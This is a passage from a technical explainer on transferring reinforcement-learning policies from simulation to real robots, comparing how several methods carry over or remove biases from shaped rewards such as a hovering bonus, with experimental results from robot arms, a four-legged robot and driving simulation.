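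A longer horizon can help. With H = 2, advancing twice earns the success reward within the horizon and is worth 0.9, while staying twice is worth 0.81 × 0.7 = 0.567. The hovering bonus of 0.2 requires an even longer horizon. Each extra step reduces the value of hovering as much as one critic update did in the earlier example, so hovering remains the better choice until H reaches 7, or 69 with γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 0.02. At H = 1 or H = 4, the robot would learn to hover even though its reward no longer includes the bonus.

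The improvability condition fails in both examples. In the first state of the chain, for instance, V_sim is 0.70, but the best action is worth only 0.63 without the shaping reward.

The earlier remedy of freezing the policy and retraining the critic on the true reward in simulation also works here if the policy is good. If the policy always hovers, the retrained critic assigns a value of 0 everywhere. These values give the robot no guidance, but they don't mislead it, and they show that the policy never succeeds.

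### Policies that explore

A policy that can't solve the real task may still collect useful data. Wagenmaker and colleagues observe that solving a task can take very precise actions, while reaching the objects and moving them around usually takes less precision. So they train a set of varied policies in simulation, run them on the target system, and use the resulting data to train the policy that will do the task.

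A task like a combination lock illustrates the idea. At each of H steps, the agent can quit for a small reward or continue. An agent that continues to the end is rewarded only if a final gamble succeeds, which has a probability of 1/4 in the simulator and 3/4 in reality. The policy that is optimal in the simulator quits early, so it never reaches the only step at which the simulator is wrong. With H = 20, an agent choosing at random makes the required 19 choices in a row about once in 500,000 attempts, while a policy that has learned in simulation to keep going reaches that step every time.

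The main theorem extends this to a wider class of tasks. If the dynamics gap is small enough, the number of real attempts needed grows as a power of the task's length, whereas it can grow exponentially with direct transfer or simple random exploration. The power is 16, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 65,536. The result shows that the approach can work in principle, but the bound is too loose to predict how many attempts a robot needs.

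The exploration policies also have to act randomly some of the time. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct two possible real worlds that differ only in the effects of two actions. An exploration policy can appear to explore thoroughly in simulation without ever taking either action, and then no amount of data it collects can distinguish the two worlds.

The theorem assumes the same reward in simulation and reality, but the experiment mentioned earlier, with two simulated versions of a robot, uses a different reward in each. The robot arm holds a pair of chopsticks and has to touch a small hanging ball with their tip. The first version penalises distance from the ball. The second gives a reward of 50 for touching the ball, which ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise. The second version also has twice the control frequency and different limits on the actions.

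In the first version, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained 20 policies together. A separate network predicted which policy had produced each state, and each policy earned a bonus for being easy to identify, which encouraged the policies to visit different states. The weight on this bonus ranged from 0 to 0.5, with the rest on the dense task reward. In the second version, a new, randomly initialized SAC learner trained on the sparse reward, using data from its own attempts and from the exploration policies.

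The new learner solved the task. When the data came instead from a policy that had solved the first version, that policy never touched the ball, and the learner made no progress. Training from scratch in the second version, without any simulated policies, worked but was much slower and ended with much lower performance. Wagenmaker and colleagues repeated the simulated training four times for the two transfer methods and ran each result twice.

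Selecting which policies and episodes to use probably contributed to this success. The candidates included copies of the policies saved throughout training, and most of them earned no reward. The researchers first spent some attempts in the second version finding the ones that touched the ball, then stored data only from episodes that earned reward. The new learner therefore had successes to learn from early on, which a policy with a success rate near zero lacks.

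In this approach the dense reward affects only which states the data covers. The new learner has neither the shaped critic nor the shaped policy, and every stored transition has the correct reward for the second version. A bias can still leave gaps in the data. If a hovering bonus dominated the task reward, the 20 policies might all learn to hover in different ways and never insert a peg. The policies still need the task reward, because policies trained only to differ from one another were much less useful in the chopstick task.

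The puck-pushing experiment described earlier kept its distance penalties, so the evidence from hardware concerns only dynamics, not the removal of shaping rewards. A hammering test between two simulators shows that engineers can combine a task policy with exploration policies. The learner started from the policy that solved the simulated task, and ten exploration policies collected additional data. It learned faster and succeeded more often than when the task policy collected all the data.

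### Dynamics without the policy or the values

*Driving Beyond Privilege* describes a way to transfer only what a shaped agent has learned about dynamics. A *teacher* agent learns to drive in CARLA, a simulator of urban traffic, with a dense reward that includes penalties for leaving the lane centre and bonuses for progress. As it learns, it trains a world model that compresses each top-down image of the road into a list of numbers called a *latent state*. The model also predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action.

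A *student* then trains its own world model, with an additional loss that penalises differences between the student's and teacher's latent states and between their predictions of the next state. Training one network to match another is called *distillation*. The student's policy and critic start from random parameters and learn from a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They are not trained to match the teacher's actions or values.

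The tasks were following a lane and overtaking a slower car. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three random seeds, on the training routes and on new ones. *Hindsight replay* is an established method for sparse rewards that relabels failed attempts as successes at reaching a different goal.

| Agent | Lane, training routes | Lane, new routes | Overtaking, training routes | Overtaking, new routes |
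|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, dense reward | 69.5 | 40.3 | 95.3 | 0.2 |
| Sparse reward alone | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse reward, hindsight replay | 66.3 | 45.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Student, sparse reward and distillation | 92.5 | 49.5 | 93.2 | 6.2 |

The student did better than its teacher in three of the four columns and nearly matched it in the fourth, while the sparse reward alone was almost useless. The student can therefore benefit from dense-reward training without inheriting the teacher's policy. On new overtaking routes, the gain is 27-fold, but the student still failed about 94% of the time. The main problem on those routes was that neither agent could apply what it had learned to unfamiliar roads, and replacing the reward did little to solve it.

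It is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the shaping, because the student's result took two rounds of training, one for the teacher and one for the student, and the teacher might also have improved with a second round. It is also unclear how the student found its first successes, since better predictions don't create reward, and an agent with the same sparse reward but no distillation never succeeded on the training routes.

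The most relevant comparison is with a student that starts from all the teacher's weights and continues training on the sparse reward, as in the standard pipeline. According to the paper, distillation beat this baseline, but the results don't include the baseline's success rates. Distillation may well be better than ordinary fine-tuning, but how much better is unknown.

Dropping the dense reward also removed its collision penalty, which may have been worth keeping. The teacher's reward subtracted 500 for each collision, while the student received 0 for any failed attempt, whether it crashed or ran out of time. On the training routes for overtaking, the student had 6.1 collisions per kilometre and the teacher had 2.9. A separate collision penalty would pass the earlier test for terms that belong in the true reward.

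All of this took place in one simulator, with the same dynamics for teacher and student. On a real car, the teacher's predictions would include the simulator's errors. The student would also learn from real data, but the loss that ties it to the teacher would keep pulling its predictions towards the teacher's.

### Freezing everything except the dynamics

*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) does almost the reverse, keeping the simulated rewards and values and updating only the dynamics on the real robot. Its world model has dynamics, reward and value models, an encoder that turns camera images or other sensor data into latent states, and a base policy that suggests actions.

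At each step, a planner samples hundreds of possible action sequences. The dynamics model predicts the latent states that would follow from each sequence, and the planner scores the sequence by its predicted rewards plus the discounted value of its last state. It then combines the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The score is very similar to the H-step objective of Yin and colleagues, except that the reward for the first steps also comes from a model trained in simulation. The planning horizon is one second for a robot arm and half a second for a four-legged robot.

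During fine-tuning, the dynamics model learns to predict the latent state that the frozen encoder computes from the robot's next observation. This training requires no reward labels, so nobody has to measure distances or even record whether an attempt succeeded.

The planner considers many bad action sequences, so the model has to identify mistakes. Levy and colleagues therefore generated simulated data with a mixture of expert policies, half-trained policies and random disturbances. In simulation, the full method inserted a peg in 90% of attempts, compared with 10% when it used the same amount of data from the expert alone.

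When tested on a real arm at inserting a peg and screwing a leg into a table, the method typically scored about twice as high as any baseline after 15 to 30 minutes of real data. One baseline, Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning, avoided the collapse that other fine-tuning methods suffered but learned much more slowly. RLPD and IQL had only sparse rewards in these tasks, without the world model or the dense guidance.

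The tests on a four-legged robot are a fairer comparison because every fine-tuning method used the same learned reward model. The robot had to cross a slippery slope and a stretch of memory foam, with 15 attempts at each. Each fine-tuning method had about 36 minutes of real data for the slope and 32 for the foam.

| Method | Slope, successes of 15 | Foam, successes of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| World model before fine-tuning | 0 | 5 |
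| Imitation policy from which RLPD and IQL started | 3 | 4 |
| RLPD | 0 | Robot became unstable |
| IQL | 0 | 6 |
| Simulation Distillation | 14 | 15 |

The improvement from 0 to 14 on the slope came from the dynamics model alone, since everything else stayed frozen. On one recorded crossing not in the training data, fine-tuning reduced the prediction error from 0.076 to 0.019, and the model began to predict the slip of a front foot. Levy and colleagues also tried updating the encoder, which destroyed performance because the frozen reward and value models no longer worked with the latent states. Updating the value model made the robot forget what it had learned in simulation.

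This is strong evidence for keeping values learned in simulation when the dynamics change, but the method never removes the shaping terms. The robot plans with frozen models of a shaped reward. For the four-legged robot, that reward combines velocity tracking with gait rewards and penalties on torque, tilt and abrupt actions. An engineer would want to keep many of these terms.

For the arm, the rewards and values come from an expert that Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*. The expert's reward is the sum of five terms: success, the object's closeness to its goal, the gripper's closeness to the object, a penalty on large or abrupt actions, and a penalty for unsafe states. Closeness terms like these can reward an arm for stopping before it finishes the task.

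The expert's training probably made this less likely. Simulated attempts began in four kinds of state, including some with the object already near its goal, so the expert practised the last step from the start, without first having to learn to approach. Yin and colleagues report that the exact weights of the reward terms had little effect on performance. In Levy and colleagues' real peg task, the predicted value rose steadily during a successful attempt and fell sharply when the robot dropped the peg in a failed one, so the values ranked at least those events correctly.

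Levy and colleagues acknowledge that frozen models can limit how good the robot becomes. Once the value model no longer distinguishes good attempts from excellent ones, better predictions of the dynamics stop helping. They suggest that near-perfect success may also require updating some of the values. A shaping bias would impose the same kind of limit, except that it would also steer the planner toward the wrong behaviour.

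### Where a hovering bonus would end up

Applying each method to an arm that learned to hover over the hole shows which biases it can pass on.

| Method | What it keeps from simulation | What judges the robot's actions | Effect of the hovering bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning | Policy, dynamics model, frozen values | True reward for H steps, then simulated values | Hovering stays best if H is short |
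| Exploration policies | Policies that collect data | True reward | Data may contain no insertions |
| *Driving Beyond Privilege* | Latent states and dynamics | True reward | Model may predict insertion poorly |
| Simulation Distillation | Encoder, base policy, frozen rewards and values | Simulated rewards and values | Hovering stays best |

With exploration policies or distilled dynamics, the arm has little to learn from until it has inserted the peg a few times. It can then recover, because successful attempts earn the true reward and fill the gap in the data. Frozen values guide the arm from its first real attempt, even if it has never succeeded, but more practice doesn't correct their errors. In Simulation Distillation, if the values are biased toward hovering, better dynamics predictions could even make the arm hover more steadily.

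The two methods that freeze values have much better evidence on real robots, so this risk is not a good reason to avoid them. The bias enters through the labels on simulated data, and a simulator can label the same attempts with the true reward. An engineer could train the expert on the shaped reward, check that it succeeds, and then train the reward and value models on the true reward, plus any penalties worth keeping, before freezing them. None of the four methods' experiments tests this combination. The main uncertainty is whether values based mostly on success would still vary enough between nearby states to guide a planner that looks only one second ahead.
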